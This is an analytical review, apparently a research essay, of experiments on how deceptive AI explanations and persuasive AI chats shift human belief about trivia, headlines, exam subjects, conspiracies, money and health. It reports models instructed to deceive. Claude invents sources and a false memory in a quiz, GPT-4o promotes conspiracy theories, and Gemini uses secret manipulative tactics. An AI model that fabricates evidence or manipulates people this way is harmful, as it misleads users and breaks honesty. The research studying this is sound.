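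For trivia, it is not even known whether deceptive explanations changed belief more than honest ones. Belief in false trivia averaged 2.27 after honest explanations and 3.47 after deceptive ones, but the average before any explanation could plausibly have been 2.5 or 3.0. If it was 2.5, deceptive explanations raised belief by 0.97 points and honest ones lowered it by 0.23. If it was 3.0, the changes were 0.47 and 0.73.

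### Why a label may be enough for trivia

In their 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose that trivia has lower stakes and less personal relevance than news, so people don't need reasons before they accept a verdict. They also note that people felt less knowledgeable about false trivia. The experiment did not measure stakes or relevance, and both ideas were formed after the results were known. Researchers could test the role of stakes directly by paying people for correct answers about trivia and checking whether a label without an explanation becomes less persuasive.

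The data on knowledge allow a partial test. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their knowledge significantly higher for false headlines (2.71) than for false trivia (2.25), but both averages were 2.28 for true statements. If low knowledge explained why labels work better on trivia, that advantage should disappear for true statements. But the gap with labels is still larger for true trivia (1.38) than for true headlines (1.01). The contribution of explanations fits the idea better. The growth in the gap differs between headlines and trivia by 0.31 points for false statements, where knowledge also differs, but by only 0.13 for true ones.

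Starting beliefs may also explain the difference. People rated false headlines at about 2.0 before any advice. They probably rated false trivia at 2.3 or higher, since their ratings were still 2.3 after the AI had correctly told them the statements were false. Many of the false headlines were far-fetched, such as the one about Cheney's execution and one in which Barack Obama announced that he was gay. Few people have a firm view on whether Idina Menzel sings "let it go" 20 times in the song from *Frozen* (the quiz answer is 21). People may accept a bare verdict on a question they have no opinion about, but need some support before they believe a claim that seems absurd.

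True statements allow a fairer comparison because people felt equally knowledgeable about true headlines and true trivia. The average ratings were 3.77 for headlines and 3.90 for trivia after honest explanations, and 2.36 and 2.25 after deceptive ones. These results are close to what the theory predicts. However, without the starting ratings for trivia, it is impossible to confirm that beliefs about true headlines and true trivia began at the same level.

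### Explanations that explain little

A less interesting possibility is that GPT-3's trivia explanations often contained no reasons. GPT-3 argued that the Empire State Building doesn't have more than 70 lifts by writing that it "has only 44 elevators", and denied that a Long Island iced tea usually contains gin by listing three other spirits. Each explanation repeats the verdict and adds a detail, so it isn't surprising that they persuaded people no more than the verdict alone did.

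The headline explanations more often gave readers reasons they could evaluate. One true headline said that rats had besieged a New York branch of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, and attacked its staff. GPT-3 generated an explanation that the headline was false because the story came from a British tabloid that cited unnamed managers, and because no reliable outlet had reported it. A real fact-checker might argue this way, and the model probably picked up the style from the sample explanations, which came from fact-checking articles.

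An exploratory analysis in the preprint gives some support to this account. Belief in a false trivia statement was 0.03 points higher for each additional word in its deceptive explanation. For false headlines, the difference was 0.01 points and not significant. The researchers did not vary length while holding the statement constant, so the longer explanations may have accompanied statements that were easier to believe.

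Some of the trivia items had errors. The full list marks the statement "Bugatti cars are made in Italy" as false, but it also gives "FALSE" as the deceptive verdict. If participants saw the item in that form, anyone who accepted the deceptive advice moved toward the truth, which would make the measured effect on trivia too small. Another explanation gave the width of the moon as 2,159,000 kilometres, more than 600 times the true value. The preprint's example reverses the answer to the item about the black box, but this is probably a misprint, because the full list correctly marks the item as false.

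The headline explanations also had faults. GPT-3 offered an irrelevant quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign to support the claim that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce. The honest explanations were not always accurate either. One called Jens Stoltenberg the deputy secretary-general of NATO when he was its secretary-general.

These flaws limit what the comparison can show about current systems. GPT-3 was weak by the standards of 2026, and a newer model could probably give a specific and plausible reason for almost any trivia answer. With such a model, the explanation increment for trivia should rise if thin explanations kept it near zero, but it should stay near zero if people accept verdicts about trivia because they don't care or have no opinion.

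### Logical flaws

Danry and colleagues also examined whether people notice when an explanation fails to support its verdict. They called an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. "Biden has never visited troops in Poland" is a valid argument against the headline that he visited them there, even though its premise is false. They classified as invalid the argument that Biden lacks the launch codes because he has no access to the procedures for ordering a nuclear strike.

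For false headlines, average belief after deceptive advice was 2.58 when the explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was invalid. The interaction term, which compares the effect of invalidity on deceptive explanations with its effect on honest ones, was −0.35 and statistically significant. For false trivia, the averages were 3.48 and 3.44, and the interaction term, −0.13, was not significant. Validity had no significant effect for true headlines or true trivia.

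The researchers conclude that teaching logic could make people more resistant to deceptive explanations. The evidence for this is thin because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, which makes the effect of validity hard to separate from the effect of the headline's subject. Of the 11 false headlines, four had valid deceptive explanations, including the headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook. The other seven had invalid ones, including the headlines about Cheney's execution and the Obamas' divorce. Readers may have rejected those stories because they were absurd, without noticing any flaw in the logic. A better test would give some readers a valid explanation and others an invalid one for the same headline.

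According to the paper, this analysis includes only people who saw explanations, but the table's totals of 11,780 headline ratings and 12,200 trivia ratings include everyone who saw only labels. If those counts are correct, the estimates include thousands of ratings made without an explanation.

How convincing an argument seems may matter more than whether it is formally valid. The researchers had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, split each explanation into separate claims and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public was to think each claim supported the verdict. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 1.26 points more belief in false headlines and 0.73 points more in false trivia, and both differences were statistically significant. This suggests that the content of explanations can matter for trivia too, even though explanations on average added nothing to the effect of a label.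 However, the scores are a language model's guesses about readers, and they have the same problem as the measure of validity, since each explanation belongs to one particular statement.

### People who thought they knew the subject

The paper warns that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation, but the coefficients point to a more modest effect. The table compares belief in false statements between people whose self-rated knowledge differed by one standard deviation, about the gap between an average and a fairly high rating.

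| Difference in belief per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge | Correct label | Wrong label | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| False trivia | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

People who rated their knowledge higher were less inclined to believe false headlines after every kind of advice, but after a deceptive explanation the difference almost disappeared. The significant coefficient that Danry and colleagues cite, 0.18, measures how much the difference shrank, not a greater belief in false headlines than other people had.

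For trivia, the corresponding coefficient is −0.16 and not significant. If anything, people who felt knowledgeable resisted deceptive explanations slightly better than others did. This may be because people who know a trivia answer usually know the exact fact in question, while people who feel well informed about politics don't necessarily know whether a particular event took place. Self-ratings measure both kinds of knowledge poorly, and participants gave them after judging the statement, when the advice had perhaps already influenced some of them.

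Results for two other traits were similar for headlines and trivia. Scores on a short test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition, did not predict resistance to deceptive advice about either. People who reported more trust in the AI were more easily misled by wrong labels, and for false statements this relationship was almost the same size for headlines (0.35 points per standard deviation) and trivia (0.38). Participants reported their trust at the end, so it may partly result from having accepted the AI's advice.

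## Seven subject areas in one experiment

In the experiment on headlines and trivia, each participant judged only one of the two subjects. Fan and colleagues gave every participant questions from a range of subjects, so differences between subjects can't come from differences between groups of people. They found that people trusted wrong answers more than right ones in business and health, but much less in mathematics, law and history. They attribute this to the kind of thinking each subject requires. Their data also point to another explanation, that some questions were harder than others for the participants.

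### The design

The 205 participants were adults from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark for testing language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, describes 57 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. Fan and colleagues merged some of these sets into broader areas. They write that there are seven areas but name only six, and they discuss results for those same six.

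Each participant saw 40 questions in random order. Each question came with an answer, wrong in 30 cases and right in 10, and a short explanation written by Llama-3.3-70B. After rating their trust from 1 to 7, participants chose a reason for the rating: they were confident in the answer whatever the explanation said, they found the explanation convincing or unconvincing, they trusted or distrusted AI in general, or something else. They did not have to answer the questions themselves. The main analyses cover 5,659 ratings of wrong answers and 1,880 of right ones. That makes 7,539 ratings, fewer than the 8,200 expected if 205 people each rated 40 answers.

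The explanations also varied in type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Random assignment should spread these styles evenly over the subjects, but the honest and deceptive explanations may have differed in style. Although Fan and colleagues write that both kinds followed the same template, their formula for the trust gap compares a deceptive explanation in a particular style with an honest one that has no special style. If the experiment followed the formula, the gap combines the effect of a wrong answer with the effect of the styling, and some of the trust in wrong answers may have come from better presentation.

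### Trust by subject

| Subject | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social science and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

All five gaps in the table are statistically significant. In the sixth area, the physical and engineering sciences, trust in right and wrong answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.42).

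Most of the variation across subjects comes from the wrong answers. Their average ratings span 1.39 points, from 3.71 to 5.10, while those for right answers span 0.48. The averages for wrong answers fall into two clusters, one slightly above 5 and one slightly below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Even in the subjects where people did best, their average rating of wrong answers was close to neutral rather than a clear rejection, although an average near 4 can also come from some people giving a 2 and others a 6.

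Politics and history may not belong at the bottom of the table. Another version of the paper gives it averages of 3.82 and 4.92, a gap of −1.10, which would put it level with social science and law. In both versions, its gap is at least as large as the gap for mathematics.

The significance tests account for chance differences in how people rated, but not for chance in which questions the researchers picked, and thousands of ratings can't fix that. If several biology questions had a wrong option that matches a popular belief, deceptive explanations would look harmful in biology, but a different selection of biology questions might make them look harmless.

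### Facts and logic

Fan and colleagues call business and health "fact-driven". They argue that people in such subjects defer to explanations that sound authoritative or quote statistics, but that in "logic-intensive or interpretive" subjects people examine the reasoning and find it inadequate.

The mathematics result fits both this reading and the theory that people resist deception where they can check an answer. The history result doesn't fit either very well. The date of a treaty is as much a fact as the position of the epiglottis, and a participant with a minute and no reference book can check both only from memory. Fan and colleagues could reply that many history exam questions are about causes and motives, which call for interpretation. But then the resistant group combines calculation, where the answer follows from the numbers, with the interpretation of events, where scholars may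 disagree for decades. The two seem to have nothing in common except that participants resisted deception in both, which is what the category is supposed to explain.

Fan and colleagues also classify business inconsistently. When they discuss styles of explanation, they group it with history, law and mathematics as "subjective or cognitively demanding", and they count the physical sciences as fact-driven. When they discuss trust by subject, they call business fact-driven. Under the earlier grouping, one fact-driven subject has a positive gap and the other has no clear gap, while the largest positive gap is in the "subjective or cognitively demanding" group. The distinction between facts and logic therefore looks more like a description made after seeing the results than a principle that could predict the result for another subject.

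### Trust by difficulty

Fan and colleagues derived three levels of difficulty from GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 9. The averages below for each level come from the figures they report and from the coefficients of their regression model.

| Difficulty | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium (4–6) | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
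| Hard (7–9) | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

The trust gap changes by 1.49 points from easy to hard questions, compared with 1.80 points from politics and history to business. Difficulty is therefore a serious rival to subject area. (The paper presents a regression coefficient of 1.49 as the difference in trust between right and wrong answers on easy questions, but it is an interaction term. The difference itself is 1.29.)

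Trust in wrong answers rose by more than a point between easy and medium questions and then stopped rising. The reversal on hard questions happened because people trusted the right answers less. Fan and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in themselves when questions get hard, and so defer to the AI. That would explain the rise in trust in wrong answers but not the fall in trust in right ones, because someone who defers to the AI should trust its right answers more too.

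A better explanation may be that the right answer to a hard question often looks wrong. In the question about swallowing, the deceptive explanation repeats the familiar story that the epiglottis acts as a lid, while the honest one gives an account that most people have never heard. If hard questions more often have a wrong answer that sounds right, readers can trust it more than the right answer even when it is argued no better.

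### Whether difficulty explains the subjects

Fan and colleagues examine difficulty and subject separately. Each participant received a balanced mix of difficulty levels and topics, but some subjects may still have had more hard questions than others, so differences between subjects could be due to difficulty.

The published averages allow a rough test of whether the subject itself matters. If the trust gap depended only on the difficulty level that GPT-4o had assigned, every subject's gap would fall between −1.29, the average for easy questions, and +0.20, the average for hard ones. Business (+0.51) and biology and health (+0.34) are both above that range.

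The negative gaps are also evidence that difficulty, as GPT-4o rated it, can't produce the whole pattern. To reach a gap of −1.03 through difficulty alone, mathematics would need at least 78% easy questions. Social science and law would need 86%, and politics and history would need 100%. If the six subjects were equally large, easy questions would make up at least 44% of the whole set, even with none in business, health or the physical sciences. In a set balanced by difficulty, they would make up about a third. Chance variation could account for part of these discrepancies, but probably not all.

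Difficulty for people might still do so, because language models judge it poorly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions that had results from real test-takers. The models saw each question with its correct answer. Li and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the questions with the human ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

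| Exam questions | GPT-4o's correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|
| SAT mathematics (US college admission) | 0.55 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.48 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.38 |
| US medical licensing | 0.19 |

GPT-4o's ratings are thus fairly informative about how hard mathematics questions are, but provide very little information about medical ones. This matters for the MMLU benchmark because its "Professional Medicine" questions come from the same medical licensing exams. The human ranking also came from medical students, who may find a question easy when a member of the public would have no hope of answering it. The levels are therefore probably even less informative about how hard the medical questions were for participants in the trust experiment.

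If many of the health questions that GPT-4o rated easy were hard for lay people, biology and health would have a less negative gap than GPT-4o's difficulty levels predict, and the subject itself would seem to be responsible. The upper limit of +0.20 would also be too low, because it is an average over questions that GPT-4o rated hard, which aren't necessarily the ones that mislead people most. The test above therefore rules out GPT-4o's difficulty levels as a full explanation, but it doesn't rule out how difficult the questions were for lay people.

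Newer models might not sort the questions any better. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 had a higher correlation than GPT-4o on the medical questions (0.36) but a lower one on SAT mathematics (0.25). *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that all the language models had trouble labelling hard reading and writing questions, and that GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Having a model take the test as if it were a student may not solve the problem either. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models used in this way can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and between tests. That variation is especially damaging to a comparison of subjects, because it distorts the results for some more than others.

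### What people already knew

How hard a question is depends largely on what people already know, and most participants probably knew few of the answers. In a test by the benchmark's developers, Mechanical Turk workers without specialist training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the workers guessed blindly whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 13% of the answers. The developers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from an educated guess.

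Those 13% are probably not spread evenly over the subjects. Most American adults have studied some history and government at school, and they hear about politics and the courts in the news. Fewer have taken a course in accounting or genetics. People can sometimes remember the answer to a history question or work out the answer to a mathematics question, which would explain why the two subjects had similar results. The distinction between facts and logic can't explain that similarity.

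However, ignorance alone can't explain a positive trust gap. People who know nothing about a question can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so their gap should be about zero if the explanations are equally good. This may be the case in the physical sciences. The gap is positive only if something makes the wrong answers more attractive than the right ones. That might be a common misconception, as with swallowing, or the styling of the explanations. Correct knowledge, ignorance and misconceptions can together account for every subject in the experiment, but this explanation is weak because, without measurements of what people believed beforehand, it could account for almost any other result too.

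The reasons that participants gave for their ratings offer some indirect evidence:

| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong / right answers) | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Confidence in the answer | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

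People distinguished right from wrong answers almost only when they relied on their own confidence in the answer. Fan and colleagues treat this confidence as prior knowledge and conclude that such knowledge can make people less accepting of deceptive explanations. But people who relied on their confidence trusted wrong answers about as much (4.47) as those who relied on the explanation did (4.53). The difference was that they trusted right answers much more. Knowing the answer helped people recognise it when the AI gave it. When the AI was wrong, this group probably included both people who knew better and people who were sure of the same mistake.

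The results for education follow the same pattern. The trust gap was −0.26 among people with a high school diploma and −0.59 among people with a master's degree, because the master's group trusted right answers more (4.97, compared with 4.63). The two groups trusted wrong answers almost equally, at 4.37 and 4.38, although Fan and colleagues describe more educated people as more resistant. Trust in wrong answers dropped more clearly with age, to 3.87 among people aged 65 or older, but that average comes from 141 ratings by about five people.

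Fan and colleagues do not divide the reasons by subject, which would be the most useful step. If prior knowledge explains the pattern, participants should have relied on it more often in history and law than in business and health. So far, participants' prior knowledge and false beliefs fit the results better than the distinction between facts and logic, but nobody measured what participants knew or believed about each question.

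### How much the trust ratings can show

The experiment's best-known claim is probably that people trust deceptive and honest explanations nearly equally, which appears in the paper's abstract. The figures behind it, 4.53 and 4.59, cover only the ratings that participants attributed to the explanation. Across all ratings, the averages are about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, a gap roughly six times as large.

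Restricting the analysis in this way also biases the result, because participants chose their reason after reading the explanation and seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a right answer could rate it highly and attribute the rating to their own confidence, which removed it from the comparison. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who had only the explanation to rely on, so it is unsurprising that they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The overall average also hides large differences between subject areas, whose gaps range from +0.51 to −1.29.

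Trust ratings don't directly measure decisions, so someone who gave a wrong answer a 3 might still have accepted it on a real exam for lack of a better idea. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without explanations, so its results can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of knowing that an AI had picked the answer, which was the larger influence for trivia. The high trust in wrong business answers may have had little to do with what the explanations said.

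Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than people would meet in ordinary chatbot use. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start of the survey to 4.5 near the end, perhaps because people grew suspicious or just tired. People would probably trust a wrong answer more if it came from a system that is usually right. Because the questions came in random order, this effect is spread over all the subjects and should change the overall level of trust more than the ranking of subjects. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to nearly 2.0 after people had "detected" ten wrong answers in a row, but they counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection, so the people with long streaks were largely those who rated everything low.

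The participants were not specialists, and Fan and colleagues caution that professionals in medicine or law may respond differently. If prior knowledge drives the pattern, the ranking of subjects depends as much on who took part as on the subjects themselves. Accountants, for example, might have the largest negative gap in business but do no better than anyone else in biology.

The ranking may also depend on the model. Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the leading systems of 2026, and a weak model's false arguments are more likely to contain a visible mistake in mathematics than in marketing, where there is often no calculation to get wrong. A stronger model might hide the faulty step better, which could shrink the advantage of mathematics.

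## Conversations with a deceptive AI about quiz questions, money, health and politics

In the experiments so far, people read a finished explanation and couldn't reply. In a conversation they can ask for evidence, but a deceptive AI can invent it. In one online quiz, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to persuade someone that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. It mentioned documents that called him Luther Martin, and when the quiz taker asked which ones, it cited the registry of a monastery in Erfurt and some early letters.

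Four teams of researchers let people talk with a persuasive AI about several topics. Two teams had the AI argue about questions of fact, and a reference book could refute most of its wrong answers. The other two had it recommend a policy, an investment, a food supplement or a way of handling a personal conflict, which are choices with no fact to look up. Only the questions of fact test deceptive explanations directly, but the recommendations may show whether people are easier to sway about money than about health or politics.

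### A quiz with a persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran the quiz in February 2025 with 1,242 people in the United States. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 answered alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. They were not allowed to search the web, so they could check claims only against their own memory.

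The quiz had three kinds of questions. Trivia questions were true/false statements, such as one about the name of Darwin's ship. "Illusion" questions paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks ahead, such as whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would close higher than on the day of the quiz.

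Everyone received £5. Another £10 each went to the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with a persuader, the 25 most accurate of those who answered alone, and the 50 most successful human persuaders. The accuracy prizes averaged about 70p per quiz taker with a persuader, so people had some reason to care about the right answer, but not a strong one.

A second study had 559 new participants and used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company. It replaced the forecasts with 12 questions about conspiracy theories, six of which described real events, and six questions about investing.

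| Correct answers | Alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuaders | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it deceived and raised it by 12.2 when it was truthful. For DeepSeek, the figures were 17.5 and 8.3. Deception moved accuracy by more points, but accuracy started high and so had further to fall than to rise. Claude's truthful arguments closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score, while its deceptive ones covered 22% of the distance to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting accuracy may have favoured deception.

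The quiz had no group that saw only the AI's choice of answer, so it can't show how much the arguments added. In the earlier trivia experiments, a wrong verdict alone produced most of the effect, and the same could be true here.

### Facts and forecasts

When Liu and colleagues excluded forecasts, leaving only trivia and illusion questions, Claude raised people's accuracy by about 14 points when truthful and lowered it by about 19 when deceptive. On average, a third of the questions were forecasts, so the overall figures imply that Claude raised accuracy on forecasts by about 9 points when truthful and lowered it by about 7 when deceptive. By this measure, people were much easier to mislead about established facts than about the future.

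However, nobody knew the right answers to the forecasts yet. The researchers gave Claude the recent trend, told it to treat the outcome it rated more likely as correct, and then had it argue for or against that outcome. The trend did not continue in 4 of the 18 cases, so some "deceptive" arguments steered people toward what later happened. Accuracy therefore understates how far Claude moved people's forecasts.

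A better comparison is how often people chose the answer Claude argued for. The forecast figures below come from the same kind of subtraction. For example, when Claude argued deceptively, people chose its answer on 45.7% of all questions and 40.0% of the factual ones, which implies 3 × 45.7 − 2 × 40.0 = 57% for forecasts.

| | Chose the correct or expected answer when Claude argued for it | Chose it when Claude argued against it | Gap |
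|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and illusion questions | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Forecasts | 78% | 43% | 35 points |

Claude influenced people's choices about equally on factual questions and forecasts. The theory of verifiability would predict a smaller gap for facts, because people can compare a claim about Darwin's ship with what they remember but can't check a forecast of next week's share prices that way. Human persuaders showed this pattern, with gaps of about 18 points for facts and 26 for forecasts. Claude therefore outperformed humans mainly on factual questions, possibly because it could supply convincing details on demand. For example, it claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that it remembered this from a history of science class.

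The factual gap also has less room to grow, since 94% is close to the maximum. Twelve of the 54 questions were so easy that more than 90% of people who took the quiz alone got each one right. The published averages imply that Claude's deceptive arguments succeeded about 30% of the time on those 12, compared with 50% on the other 42. Knowing the answer therefore helped people resist, but a short chat still talked many of them out of something that almost everyone knows.

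People's accuracy on trivia and illusion questions was 27 points higher when DeepSeek argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. The averages imply a gap of about 24 points for the conspiracy and investment questions together. The difference between the two gaps is too small, and the calculation too rough, to conclude that people were easier to mislead on one group of questions than the other.

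People also learned about the persuader over time. Their agreement with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its truthful arguments showed no clear decline. Agreement with human persuaders did not fall. An AI that repeatedly deceives someone may therefore lose influence, but half of Claude's arguments were meant to mislead, which gave people more chances than usual to notice the deception.

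### Conspiracy theories that people are unsure about

In the headline experiment, deceptive explanations had more room than honest ones to move people's ratings. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem because its participants started near the middle. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, and the average initial belief was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI, a version of GPT-4o in the three experiments below, then argued either for or against the theory.

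An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for them was nearly always deliberate deception about a question of fact.

| Average change in belief | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the deceptive and truthful arguments were about equally strong on average, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. This supports the suspicion that unequal starting points produced much of the apparent advantage of deception in other studies. However, with the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Truthful arguments more often changed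 someone's mind completely, while deceptive ones more often produced a small shift.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate information. Its arguments for conspiracy theories lost more than half their effect, while its arguments against them remained about as strong as before. A deceptive case built mostly from true sentences, like the one about vaccine production, therefore seems considerably weaker than one that relies on false claims. Even with this instruction, the fact-check rated 5.9% of the claims in favour of the theories as clearly false, down from 22.8%.

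The result applies to people who had not made up their minds. Someone who is sure the moon landings happened may be much harder to persuade that a film studio staged them.

### Policies, funds and supplements

The largest of the four projects compared topics directly, but it used questions without right answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments by the AI company Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The AI was Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model than the others in this section.

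In the policy task, participants gave their view on a national issue, such as whether the British government should end tax breaks for private schools. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects or less certain ones. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements, so participants could not have known about them beforehand.

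Participants then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one side. Some versions also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others had instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. A comparison group instead turned over cards with short arguments for one side.

Akbulut and colleagues counted four outcomes as successes. Participants who began on the opposite side could switch to the side the AI promoted. Those who were neutral or already on its side could strengthen their view by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could also agree in principle to act, for example by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. Finally, they could commit part of their bonus payment, for example to a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

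The results are odds ratios. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. In the finance task, 327 people switched and 175 did not after talking with the manipulative Gemini, which gives odds of 1.87. After the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini did no better than the cards.

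| Manipulative Gemini compared with the cards | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 3.44 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Strengthened their view | 4.76 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| Took a step in principle | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| Committed money | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

Gemini affected beliefs about finance the most and beliefs about health the least. Its effect on what people did afterwards varied much less by topic, and its effect on the steps people agreed to in principle was largest for policy.

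The cards complicate this ranking. They were unusually persuasive in the health task, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users, and this made Gemini's contribution there seem small. The published counts give the actual share of people who moved:

| | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, cards | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| Switched sides, manipulative Gemini | 65% | 49% | 55% |
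| Strengthened their view, cards | 17% | 47% | 58% |
| Strengthened their view, manipulative Gemini | 49% | 56% | 59% |

More people switched sides after talking to Gemini about health than about policy. The finance task had by far the highest odds ratio for strengthening with Gemini, but the lowest share of people who strengthened their view. The ratio was high because the cards had hardly any effect in that task. These experiments are therefore good evidence that conversation added most in finance, but not that people are most easily influenced about finance in general.

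Gemini may also have argued less well about health. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it follow its instructions closely. If so, part of the difference between topics comes from Gemini's training and could change with the next version.

In finance and policy, the instruction to manipulate made little difference. The odds ratio for switching in finance was 3.44 with the manipulative version and 3.05 with the version told not to deceive. In policy, the ratios were 2.10 and 1.83. Health was the only subject in which the manipulative version made significantly more people switch. But an open recommendation of a risky fund can be honest, so this comparison is of little help in judging whether false explanations work as well as true ones.

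### Financial and emotional decisions

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed imaginary situations with an AI and rated four options before and after the conversation. Some situations were about purchases and others about emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people. The researchers had designated one option as best and three as harmful. A harmful option might be buying too much or blaming oneself, for example. These judgments are reasonable, but participants could not look them up. A neutral AI tried to help, while two manipulative ones secretly promoted a harmful option.

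| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral AI | Manipulative AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 33.1 points |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 29.5 points |

The second manipulative AI, which also had a list of psychological tactics, did about as well as the first, with 59.6% and 41.5%.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation about money, partly because the overall rate of harmful choices was higher in the financial situations than in the emotional ones. But people also made more harmful choices in the financial situations with the neutral AI. Susceptibility should be judged by how much manipulation increased harmful choices, and on the researchers' standardised measure the increase was the same in the financial and emotional situations (0.68). The paper's abstract also gives different financial figures,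 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the manipulative one. If those are correct, manipulation added 26.5 percentage points, less than in the emotional situations.

Switches to the best option more clearly suggest a larger effect in the financial situations. The manipulative AI reduced these switches from 31.7% to 5.3% in the financial situations and from 28.2% to 11.7% in the emotional ones. Overall, the results are compatible with a somewhat larger effect for financial decisions, but with three situations of each kind, the choice of situations could easily explain the difference.

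### Whether conversation changes the order of topics

Fan and colleagues tested single explanations and found misplaced trust in business and health but not in politics and history. In the DeepMind experiments, people were also easier to influence about money than about politics. The result for health depends on the measure. Health ranks last by odds ratio but second by the share of people who switched sides, and the latter ranking would match the order that Fan and colleagues found.

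The match may be accidental, because the tasks share little beyond their labels. An exam question about politics has a right answer, which people may know. A question about tax breaks for private schools is about what the government should do, so someone who changes their mind has not necessarily been deceived.

The quiz and the conspiracy experiments are closer to the earlier ones, and there is no sign of large differences between topics in the quiz. Claude's gap was about the same for facts and forecasts, and DeepSeek's was similar for general knowledge and for conspiracies and investing. Perhaps conversation reduces such differences, because an AI that can respond to doubts can find something persuasive to say about almost any topic. The DeepMind results partly support this. The share of people who strengthened their view ranged from 17% in finance to 58% in health after the cards, but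 only from 49% to 59% after the conversations with the manipulative Gemini. For switching sides, however, the spread between topics was no smaller after the conversations.

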